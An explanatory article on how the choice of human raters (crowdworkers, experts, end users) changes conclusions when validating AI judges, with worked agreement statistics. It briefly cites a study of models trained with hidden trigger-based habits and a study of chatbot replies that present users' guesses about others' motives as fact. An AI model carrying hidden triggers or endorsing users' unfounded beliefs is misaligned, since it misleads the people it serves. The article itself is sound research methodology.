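# Choosing which humans serve as ground truth for validating AI judges

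## How an AI judge is checked against human labels

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, filter toxic text, count how often attacks on a chatbot succeed, and produce the preference data on which other models train. People used to do this grading, and their grades remain the usual standard. To show that a judge works, its developers have people grade a sample of the same outputs, and they report how often the judge and the people agree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this practice meta-evaluation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). The result depends a good deal on who the people are, and researchers have used graduate students, anonymous website visitors, physicians, gig workers and their own co-authors.

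### What the judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its common name and described its two main formats. In single-output grading, the judge receives a question and one answer, often with a rubric, and returns a verdict such as pass or fail, or a score out of ten. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison is harder to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. Single scores can miss a small difference between two good answers and can drift when the judge model changes.

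Researchers use AI judges to label more responses than people feasibly could. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, used a judge for its full set of responses because labelling them all by hand was not feasible. But a judge should replace human labellers only if there is some evidence that it can do their job. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer judges still need to be checked because a judge may be consistent and still wrong.

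A second AI judge cannot provide this check either, because both models may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make it look credible. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, two frontier models from different vendors gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items and agreed far more closely than the human raters did with one another.

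### The check, step by step

Checking a judge starts with a validation set, the items that both the humans and the judge will grade. A random sample shows how the judge does on ordinary material but may contain very few of the rare cases that matter most. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends combining a random sample with cases chosen to be hard.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives an unusually full example of checking a judge against human labels. The researchers trained language models to describe their own hidden habits, such as switching into French on a trigger, and a judge decided whether each description matched the real habit. To test the judge, they sorted the responses into 32 groups by habit, training method and the judge's verdict, and took up to seven from each, 173 in all. Overall accuracy on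 such a sample mostly reflects the quotas, so the researchers reported precision (the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that the humans confirm) and recall (the share of the humans' "yes" labels that the judge also gives).

The rater pool, the group of people who supply the labels, varies between studies. The self-report study used its first author and three unpaid volunteers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used one expert to label a sample of 320 responses and a second to label 100 of those. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, 468 workers on the crowdwork platform Prolific assessed 900 responses, with about five workers per response.

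The human raters' instructions should ask the same question that the judge's prompt asks. Studies don't always do this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three papers that had tested judges on SummEval, a public set of human-graded summaries. The human graders had assessed five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges graded summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that ended at 3, 5, 10 or 100, and one paper gave its judge no definition of "fluency". If the judge and humans then disagree, nobody can tell whether the judge graded badly or did a different task. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining scientific hypotheses, avoided this problem by giving its human raters the judge's exact prompt. A small pilot round, which Chehbouni and colleagues recommend in *LLJ Cards*, can also expose unclear guidelines before the main labelling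 starts.

The raters then label the items without seeing one another's labels or the judge's verdict. If a rater sees a model's suggestion first, the label is AI-assisted, and checking the judge against it may partly compare AI output with other AI output. In the self-report study, the raters also did not know which training method had produced each response, and the researchers fixed the written guidelines before labeling began.

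When several people label the same item, researchers must combine their answers into a reference label, which is treated as correct when the judge is scored. This is usually a hard label, a single answer such as the majority vote. Researchers can also settle disagreements by adjudication (a further decision, by one person or by discussion), keep the spread of answers as a soft label, or estimate the unseen correct answer with a latent-truth model. How they combine the labels matters even with two raters. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only if both humans had flagged it. The resulting reference contains fewer flagged errors than either rater's own labels, so a judge that flags as many errors as an ordinary human will tend to look too strict.

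### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge's grade equals the reference label. It is easy to misread because it depends on how many options the raters had and which items the analyst leaves out. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 labellers, mostly graduate students. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with them 66% of the time when ties counted as an option and 85% when only untied votes counted. Random guessing would have given 33% and 50%, respectively. The well-known claim that GPT-4 matched people more than 80% of the time is based on the untied votes.

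Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters answered independently, each keeping their own overall mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and can count a small difference on an ordered scale as less disagreement than a large one.

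Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If one answer is rare, two raters will often agree just by giving the common one, which raises Pₑ and lowers kappa. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians checked a judge on 234 medical answers. Each agreed with the judge on about 82% of them, yet the kappas were only 0.36 and 0.26. The paper attributes this to the rarity of positive cases and not to genuine disagreement. Rarity is at best half the explanation, because the physicians graded the same answers and reached 93.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.78 with each other. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 71% between the two physicians, and about 71% and 76% between each physician and the judge, so rarity lowers all three kappas to a similar degree. The rest of the gap reflects real disagreement, since the judge differed from each physician on about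 18% of answers, compared with about 6% between the two physicians.

The comparison with the physicians' own agreement is an example of a human-human baseline, which measures how well members of the rater pool agree with one another. The baseline can show that a low judge score is close to human agreement, or that a respectable one falls well short of it. On one difficult distinction in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, judge and expert reached a kappa of just 0.52, but the two experts reached only 0.54 with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge scored 0.69 and 0.64 against two human reviewers who agreed with each other at 0.82. When human raters barely agree, the check fails. Raters in the astronomy pilot reached a kappa of 0.17, and the paper concludes that no judge can be validated "against a reference that does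 not exist".

Even good agreement with a sound baseline does not show what the judge is responding to. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the question set built by Zheng and colleagues. A judge could also get a fair part of its agreement from surface form.

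### One judge, two rater pools

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers and passes 70. Its developer then has crowdworkers and experts separately grade the same answers. The crowdworkers also pass 70, including 62 that the judge passed. The experts pass only 50, including 42 that the judge passed.

| | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and humans both pass | 62 | 42 |
| Judge passes, humans fail | 8 | 28 |
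| Judge fails, humans pass | 8 | 8 |
| Judge and humans both fail | 22 | 22 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 64% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.28 |

For the crowdworkers, chance agreement is 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 for a shared pass plus 0.3 × 0.3 for a shared fail), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.62. For the experts, chance agreement is 0.50 (0.7 × 0.5 plus 0.3 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.64 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.28.

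The judge and the answers are the same in both comparisons. Many papers use a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch based on their own opinion. On that scale, a developer who asked only the crowdworkers could report "substantial" agreement, while one who asked only the experts would have to report "fair" agreement. All of the extra disagreement is in the table's cell for answers that the judge passes and the humans fail, and that cell grows from 8 to 28. The judge is therefore lenient by the experts' standard, but this does not establish that their standard is the right one.

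A difference of this size occurred in the self-report study, where the judge that matched descriptions to hidden habits reached a kappa of 0.61 against the first author and 0.31 against the majority of the volunteers. This comparison is rougher than the invented one because the volunteers' figure covers only 82 of the 173 responses. Still, a reader who saw only the first figure would think much better of the judge than one who saw only the second.

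### Fact, preference or rule

What "pass" means determines which of the two columns describes the judge better. A reference label can represent a fact, a preference, or the correct application of a written rule, and public test collections often contain more than one kind. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether judges change their verdicts when the request is reworded, takes some items from TruthfulQA, where labels record whether a statement is accurate, and others from MT-Bench, where labels record which answer people preferred. *JudgeProfile* (2026) also combines pairs that have a recorded human preference with pairs for which a benchmark supplies the choice.

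Whether an answer is factually correct does not depend on who labels it. An answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug is wrong even if every member of a panel passes it. The people best placed to judge factual correctness are those who know the subject or have the time and means to look it up.

When human labels record preferences, the ground truth should come from the people the answers were written for. A pharmacologist can confirm that an answer gives a patient the right dose, but can't decide for the patient whether the explanation was clear. One group's preferences are evidence about another's only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

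Trained raters can often judge whether a response follows a written rule, such as a company's policy on which requests its chatbot should refuse, but the people who wrote the rule, or are now responsible for it, have the best claim to settle what it means. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that one human rater used a rubric to sort 105 responses by type of behaviour and agreed with the judge on 68.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.564. The paper presents this only as agreement with one rater's application of the rubric. The judge matched the rater on 67 of the 74 responses that the rater called compliance, refusal or a request for clarification, but on only 5 of the other 31. The rater and judge may well have read part of the rubric differently, and more raters would not by themselves show which reading its writers intended.

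A single answer can raise all of these questions. The dose may be correct, the patient may find the wording cold, and the developer may forbid its chatbot to give doses at all. A rater who has only a "pass" button must decide for themselves which of these to grade. The kind of question also affects how closely AI judges and people agree. In a qualitative comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), they agreed on fact-based items but disagreed on items that required understanding the user's situation, such as medically accurate answers that overlooked what a treatment would cost.

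Four main groups could supply the labels. Crowdworkers, whom platforms pay by the task, can report their own preferences and apply simple instructions in large numbers, although *HumanAgencyBench* states that they are "not a source of ground truth" on how assistants behave. Domain experts, such as physicians grading medical answers, have the strongest claim to serve as ground truth on questions of fact in their field, and the method in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) also has them define good evaluation. End users, who ask the question or will act on the answer, have the strongest claim on preference. Policy authors wrote the rule that the judge applies and can say which cases they meant it to cover.

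## Crowdworkers compared with domain experts

The choice between crowdworkers and domain experts is usually between many cheap labels and a few expensive ones. It may also change the conclusion about the AI judge, and the best evidence on that comes from studies in which both groups worked on the same material. Researchers sometimes rely on assumption instead of making this comparison. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested language models on labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine, but left out crowdworkers because they might not provide satisfactory labels.

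### What each group looks for

A rater can only mark an answer down for something they thought to look for. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five registered dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users about what they would look for in a response. The lay users had previously seen a nutrition professional or had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each participant read three prompts from one field, such as a request for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three AI-generated responses to each prompt and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models went through the same two steps.

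The dietitians used knowledge that was not in the prompts to write their criteria. One wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. Another ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting as weight-loss advice. Lay users asked for a full list of ingredients, examples of high-protein foods and a basic explanation of Crohn's disease. No lay user in the nutrition group wrote a criterion about the safety of a diet before or after reading the responses, while the dietitians averaged 1.2 such criteria before and 2.0 after. In mathematics, no lay user wrote a criterion about whether the concepts or the mathematical language were correct.

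The difference between crowdworkers and domain experts matters most when an answer is wrong but reads well. One AI response in the study recommended weight-loss diets that the paper describes as potentially harmful, and a dietitian added criteria in response that excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling. A reader who wasn't checking for safety would have no reason to fail that answer.

Lay users noticed some things that the experts missed at first. They asked for bullet points, headings and visual aids before seeing any output, while the experts wrote nothing about visual formatting until they saw responses. The paper concludes that lay users put more weight on whether an answer is understandable, but its counts only partly support this. After reading the nutrition responses, the dietitians averaged 4.2 criteria about understandability and the lay users 1.8. Experts seem able to recognise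 a confusing answer once they see one. With only five people in each group, though, one participant who wrote many criteria could shift any of these averages.

The models' criteria sometimes contradicted the experts'. One model-written criterion required the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. Another required a breakdown of the next steps in solving an equation, while a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step. An AI judge that followed the models' criteria would reward answers that these experts would mark down. Like the teacher, a lay user wanted the student to finish the problem alone, so lay people and experts do not always disagree.

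In an earlier experiment from 2024, the same group studied grades rather than criteria. Registered dietitians and clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI outputs in their own fields, and AI judges compared outputs for the same tasks. On overall preference, the experts and the judges agreed 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. If neither side could declare a tie, chance agreement would be about 50%. Agreement also varied with the aspect of the answer they were asked to compare.

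These figures are lower than the agreement on untied votes that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and their labellers, but this doesn't show that judges predict lay preferences better than expert ones, because the two studies used different questions and answers. To isolate the effect of the raters, a study has to keep the items fixed and change only who rates them.

### Both groups on the same conversations

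*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of 200 text conversations by three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models. In each conversation, one person shares a personal problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own rating scheme, with 21 questions in total. Some questions were about visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. Others were about impressions, such as whether the reply showed an understanding of the other person's feelings.

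The paper measures agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large gaps on the rating scale more than small ones. The experts' median kappa with one another was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in the main analysis, reached a median of 0.60 against the experts' median ratings. The crowdworkers were less reliable than both the experts and Gemini.

Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that crowdworkers paid for very short tasks tend not to read long guidelines, so more detailed instructions help little. The second is that people who do not write highly empathic replies may also fail to recognise them. In earlier studies, most ordinary people asked to write comforting messages produced ones that were only moderately empathic by a trained rater's standard. The second explanation is a conjecture, but it would apply to any skill that most people believe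 they have.

In the previous section's invented example, the judge looked better against crowdworkers' labels than against experts' labels. Here the opposite is probably true. If a judge mostly agrees with experts but the crowd does not, the judge is likely to score badly against crowd labels, and a developer with only those labels might discard a good judge.

There are two reasons not to treat the expert ratings as definitive. The paper states that experts were consistently more reliable than the models, yet the three models' median agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.60, compared with 0.55 among the experts. Also, one of the four schemes asks how the reply would make the person with the problem feel, and three communication experts can agree on that and still be wrong about how the person would feel.

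### Where crowds do well

Crowdworkers have a better record when they can judge a quality from the text alone. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and then writes an answer that cites them. It used 65 search topics, each with three answers by people and three by GPT-4o. Five crowdworkers compared each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven questions, including which answer covered more aspects of the topic, went into more detail, was easier to follow and was better overall. In total, 420 workers made 47,320 judgments.

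Raw agreement was poor, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. Gienapp and colleagues then applied MACE, a latent-truth model that estimates each worker's competence, and removed roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. Alpha rose to 0.41. They also removed about a fifth of the pairs, those on which workers reached no majority for most of the questions. This raised alpha to 0.48, which they regard as reliable by the standards of earlier work.

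Some of this improvement is built into the method. MACE estimates competence largely from how well a worker's answers match other workers', so removing low-scoring workers tends to raise agreement whether or not the remaining workers are right. Removing pairs without a majority has the same effect.

Other evidence from the study is harder to dismiss. Agreement barely changed with the order in which the two answers appeared. The workers' answers about coverage also correlated only weakly with their answers about logical flow and style, as one would expect if they judged each quality separately. GPT-4o, as the judge, gave much the same verdict whichever question it received. Its agreement with the crowd's combined labels was close to zero on every question, with alphas between 0.00 and 0.16. Gienapp and colleagues suggest that it was detecting a general preference. The crowd distinguished the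 qualities better than GPT-4o did in this experiment, though a newer model may separate them better.

The study left out factual correctness and consistency with the cited sources, because judging either would have required comparing each answer closely with its documents. An answer that misreported its sources in clear, well-organised prose could therefore have won on all seven questions. The crowd's success is limited to qualities a careful reader can judge without checking anything, but many validation sets also include qualities that require checking.

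### Expertise from belonging to a community

The experts discussed so far have held professional qualifications, but some posts are hard to interpret for anyone who does not know the place and the people involved. Between 2018 and 2019, researchers in social work and computer science ran into this problem when they tried to build software to detect aggression and loss in Twitter posts by young people in Chicago neighbourhoods with high levels of gang violence.

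*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) rejected crowdsourcing because interpreting the posts depended on local context and showing them to anonymous workers raised serious privacy concerns. Instead, each post received two labels from social work students, who had completed a five-stage training process, and two from domain experts. The experts were Black and Latino men and women from the neighbourhoods in question who had ties to local violence prevention programmes. Their judgments also helped to reconcile and validate the final labels.

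*Annotating Social Media Data From Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared how Chicago-based domain experts and graduate students had labelled 1,851 tweets containing images. Patton and colleagues concluded that the disagreements were worth studying in their own right and that labelling posts from vulnerable populations requires domain expertise. The students had university training and specific preparation for the task, so more care or better instructions would not necessarily have resolved the disagreements.

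They lacked knowledge from outside the text. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) argues that young people formerly involved with gangs better understand local language, culture and events. A rater who has not heard of a death may not recognize a post as mourning and could mistake it for a threat. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) used 4,936 tweets connected with one Chicago gang member and people around her. Local youth explained slang to the social work researchers and helped settle their disagreements. The researchers needed this help even though they had already been studying these gangs.

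These projects trained classifiers, but validating AI judges poses the same difficulty. If a judge has to decide whether a post in local slang is a threat, checking its answer requires people who speak that way, and a local teenager may understand the post better than an outsider with a doctorate.

### Many cheap labels or a few informed ones

A large enough crowd of mediocre raters can outperform one good rater if the crowd's mistakes are independent. For example, if each worker labels an item correctly with a probability of 0.7, the majority vote of five workers is right about 84% of the time, and that of 25 workers about 98% of the time. A crowd also shows how widely opinions vary, which a single expert cannot do.

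Adding crowdworkers makes the majority label less accurate when most workers make the same mistake. If only 30% of workers would notice an error in an answer, a majority vote of five gets the label right about 16% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 about 2% of the time. The calculation assumes that workers err independently, but a plausible error fools most people for the same reason, so the assumption fails in the cases where it is needed.

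The second argument for crowdworkers is cost. In the study by Gienapp and colleagues, a combined label from five workers cost about $0.30, at an hourly rate of $13.20. Professional time costs far more in most fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review by Li, Li and colleagues, calls expert labels the gold standard but also slow and expensive, which limits the size of datasets. A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between 1,000 items with crowd labels and a few dozen with expert labels, which are too few to reveal much about rare failures. Crowd labels are still expensive compared with the AI judge's own, since GPT-4o's judgments in the Gienapp study cost less than half a cent each.

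A common compromise is to have crowdworkers label every item and experts label only those on which the crowdworkers disagree. *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017) did this with 1,585 tweets. The method reserves expert time for doubtful cases, but it cannot catch an error that nearly every crowdworker overlooks, because the experts never see that item. Having experts check a random sample of the items on which the crowdworkers agreed would give some idea of how many such errors there are.

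Crowdworkers also resemble the general public more closely than specialists do, which is an advantage when the label records how an answer strikes an ordinary reader. But they are not a random sample of readers, because platforms and researchers select them. Gienapp and colleagues, for instance, accepted only native English speakers who lived in countries where English is an official language and had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 99%.

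The reason to use experts is that they can catch errors that a majority of crowdworkers would miss. This reason is strongest in fields where a mistake does harm and looks like competent advice. It gives little reason to prefer experts for judging whether a layout is clear or a tone is pleasant.

### When the experts disagree

Experts also disagree among themselves, and this is a common argument against giving their labels special standing. The two experts in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* agreed only modestly. In the empathy study, the weighted kappas between experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 depending on the question. Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (a median of 0.77) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29).

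Whether the conclusion follows depends on why crowds and experts differ. If they differ because the questions are vague, crowds should agree with experts more on the questions where experts agree with one another. Across the 21 questions in Kumar and colleagues' results, agreement among experts had a correlation of 0.67 with agreement between experts and the model, but only 0.17 with agreement between experts and crowdworkers. Vague questions therefore do not seem to account for most of the gap between crowds and experts. The test is weak, because a correlation of 0.17 over 21 points is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6, and many of the questions overlapped in meaning.

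The tweets about suicide give the reply more support. Crowdworkers had disagreed on all 1,585 of them, and the reported percentages imply that the two experts agreed with each other on only about 1,040. Where the experts agreed, their label matched the crowd's combined label 84% of the time. The experts therefore confirmed the crowd's label on about 870 tweets (55% of the total), disagreed with each other on about 540 (34%), and agreed on a different label for about 170 (11%).

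Something similar happened in the retrieval study. Three of the paper's authors acted as experts on 30 pairs that crowdworkers had found hardest, and their average alpha was 0.03. They chose the neutral option more often than the workers did, which may be the better answer when two responses are about equally good. But they were experts in search technology, not in the topics of the answers, so we can't infer from this result how a doctor would judge a medical answer.

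Low agreement among experts is a reason to distrust their labels on the items where they disagree, but not a reason to prefer a group that agrees more. Suppose ten of 100 medical answers contain a dangerous dose. Two physicians fail all ten but disagree about the style of 20 others, so they agree on 80 answers. Two crowdworkers notice none of the doses, pass all ten, and disagree about the style of ten others, so they agree on 90. The crowdworkers have the higher human-human baseline, but a judge that copied them would pass all ten dangerous answers.

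### Where the choice of group changes the result

The choice between crowdworkers and experts matters most when raters need knowledge that the answer does not supply to spot a fault, such as an unsafe diet presented as a normal option, a misused mathematical term, or a phrase that means something different in one part of Chicago. Lay raters are likely to pass dietary and mathematical errors that experts would fail, so a lenient AI judge will seem more accurate than it is when validated against crowd labels. With local slang, an outsider may miss a threat or see one where there is none.

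Expertise can also matter when a fault is visible but takes training to recognise, as with empathy. Crowd labels for such qualities may be noisy enough to make a good judge look bad. The case for paying experts is much weaker for qualities that a careful reader can compare directly. Gienapp and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed most on which of two answers covered the topic more broadly and which gave more detail, and neither question requires a professional qualification. When two answers are nearly equal, using a different group of labellers may change individual labels without making them more trustworthy.

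Most validation sets mix items that crowdworkers can judge with items that need an expert, and a single agreement figure can hide the difference between the two. Suppose five answers in 100 contain an error that only an expert would notice, and crowdworkers and experts agree on the rest. Replacing the crowdworkers with experts would then change a judge's raw agreement with the human labels by at most five percentage points. A judge that missed all five errors could still agree with the experts on up to 95% of the answers.

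## End users as the reference

Crowdworkers and experts usually label responses to questions they didn't ask, so they have to guess what the user wanted. If a user asks for a quick dinner recipe, only the user knows whether "quick" meant ten minutes or forty. When a label is supposed to record the user's preference, the user's own label is therefore more direct evidence than an outsider's estimate.

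### Askers and outsiders

Researchers who test search engines ran into this difference long before AI judges existed. Their test collections consist of topics, which describe what someone is looking for, and human labels that mark which documents are relevant. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) tested whether it matters who does the labelling by comparing three groups of raters in enterprise search, where people look for documents within an organisation. "Gold standard" raters had written the topics and were experts in the search task. "Silver standard" raters were experts but had not written the topics, and "bronze standard" raters were not experts and had not written the topics. Because gold and silver raters were both experts, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of having written the topic.

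The three groups often disagreed about which documents were relevant. Bailey and colleagues then scored search systems with each group's labels and found small but consistent changes in scores and rankings. They concluded that bronze raters may be able to replace the others if comparisons between systems are treated with some caution, but that gold raters are preferable. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer collection, in which two additional annotators relabelled every topic. Agreement was low, but the ranking of systems stayed stable.

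Outsiders can rank systems in the same order as askers even when the two groups often disagree on individual answers, because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose askers accept 70% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's, and an outsider gives the opposite label on a random fifth of the items. The outsider will accept about 62% of A's answers and 56% of B's, so A still ranks higher. This works only if the outsider's errors fall evenly on both systems. If one system makes more of the mistakes that outsiders overlook, the order can reverse.

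Someone validating an AI judge counts agreement item by item, so stable rankings help them little. In the example, a judge that matched the askers perfectly would agree with the outsider on only 80% of items. The 2025 study found a similar ceiling by scoring the additional annotators as if they were search systems. It put a reasonable upper bound at about 0.81 on a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, where 1 is perfect.

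*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested outsiders' guesses more directly. For 300 cases from a collection of opinion surveys, crowdworkers saw a profile of the respondent and guessed which of two answers that person had given. The majority vote of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. If a judge and a group of outsiders rely on the same stereotypes, they could often agree with each other and still be wrong about the person.

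A person's chatbot prompts may reveal more about what they want than a survey profile does. On a dataset in which people from 75 countries gave feedback on their own chatbot conversations, GPT-4 correctly predicted their choices 72.8% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of predicting preferences to profiles that lack the relevant information, which a stronger model could not supply.

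### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects labels on a large scale from the people who ask the questions. A visitor to this public website types a prompt, reads two anonymous models' answers and votes for the better one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". In the platform's paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared users' votes with labels from two graduate students, whom they called experts. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

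| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 judge and users | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 judge and experts | 81.0% and 78.5% | 76.3% and 79.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
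| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, experts | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The win rates fit this explanation, since the experts who checked facts preferred the stronger model more often than the users did. But the experts had not written the prompts. Some users may have chosen the weaker model's answer because it was closer to what they wanted, which would lower the agreement figures just as a missed error would. In the comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed more with the users than with the first expert.

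*VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on conversations about images, found a smaller gap. Excluding ties, users agreed with PhD students 72% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. Neither comparison involved typical users of a finished product. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and someone testing a chatbot may not need the answer.

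Later work found that Arena users' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The rise also appeared within the votes of individual users, tracked by an identifier derived from their network address. Users who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

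Users' labels of whether an answer is acceptable therefore go out of date even when the answers stay the same. A judge that matched users' standards in 2023 would have looked too lenient by the following summer. Labels of which answer is better seem to last longer. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by estimating it from votes on other unchanged models. This suggests that developers could have current users regrade some older items and adjust for the difference.

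### Emotional support and what lay raters miss

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a reply can feel supportive while doing something a trained rater would want to flag. Its three studies used replies to 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

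With a clinical psychologist, the researchers defined nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis grouped into three factors:

- **Soothe** covers validating feelings, calming distress and affirming the person's worth.
- **Reframe** covers offering another interpretation, explaining a psychological pattern and disputing the person's judgment of who is to blame.
- **Endorse** covers presenting the person's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, agreeing with their moral judgments and intensifying the emotion.

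For each behaviour, a rater marks whether it is present and, if so, rates its severity from 1 to 4. The scheme counts "They clearly don't respect you" as endorsement because the reply has no basis for a claim about what the other people think. Saying that something felt deliberate to the person, without claiming that it was, does not count as endorsement.

In the first study, two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 8,930 replies. The friend and therapist roles both made replies more soothing than the default. The friend role also increased endorsement by 0.21 standard deviations and slightly reduced reframing, while the therapist role reduced endorsement by 0.10 and increased reframing by 0.22.

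The second study checked the judges against two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme. Each annotator independently coded 60 replies without knowing the assigned role or the judges' scores. The researchers chose replies with a wide range of endorsement scores so the sample would include enough clear cases.

In the third study, 94 American adults recruited through Prolific rated 90 replies, including those 60, and about three people rated each reply. They used a simplified version of the coding scheme and also rated helpfulness and desirability. Both clinically trained annotators had marked 30 instances of endorsing behaviour as present, and a majority of the lay raters detected 18 of them (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Lay raters marked 86% of the absent cases as absent.

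Their overall ratings differed little between the roles. Average helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, and desirability did not differ significantly. A judge that predicted these ratings perfectly would, on average, score replies that questioned the person's interpretation about the same as replies that confirmed it.

The choice of reference also changed how good the two AI judges looked. The table gives weighted kappas between each judge's ratings and each group's average ratings.

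| | Expert with expert | Qwen with experts | Qwen with lay raters | Claude with experts | Claude with lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

A developer who had asked only lay raters would probably have rejected both judges. Part of the gap may come from the simplified scheme and the larger set of replies that lay raters saw. The experts' agreement with each other on Endorse was also low, with a wide confidence interval (0.04 to 0.64). The judges' higher figures do not mean they were better than the experts, because averaging two people's ratings removes some of their individual quirks.

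The lay raters were outsiders reading about a stranger's distress, although the paper's title suggests they were users. The people who wrote the posts might have answered differently. Someone who believes their boss lied may be even less likely than a lay rater to notice that a reply treats the lie as a fact. They may also have good evidence that neither the lay raters nor the clinically trained annotators could see. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly.

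### Who can say that an answer was good

The argument for using end users as the reference is that satisfaction is the user's own reaction. Experts can only predict that reaction, and Dong and colleagues' results show how often outsiders predict wrongly. On this view, a developer whose judge estimates user satisfaction should check it against users' own labels and count an expert's disagreement with a user as the expert's mistake.

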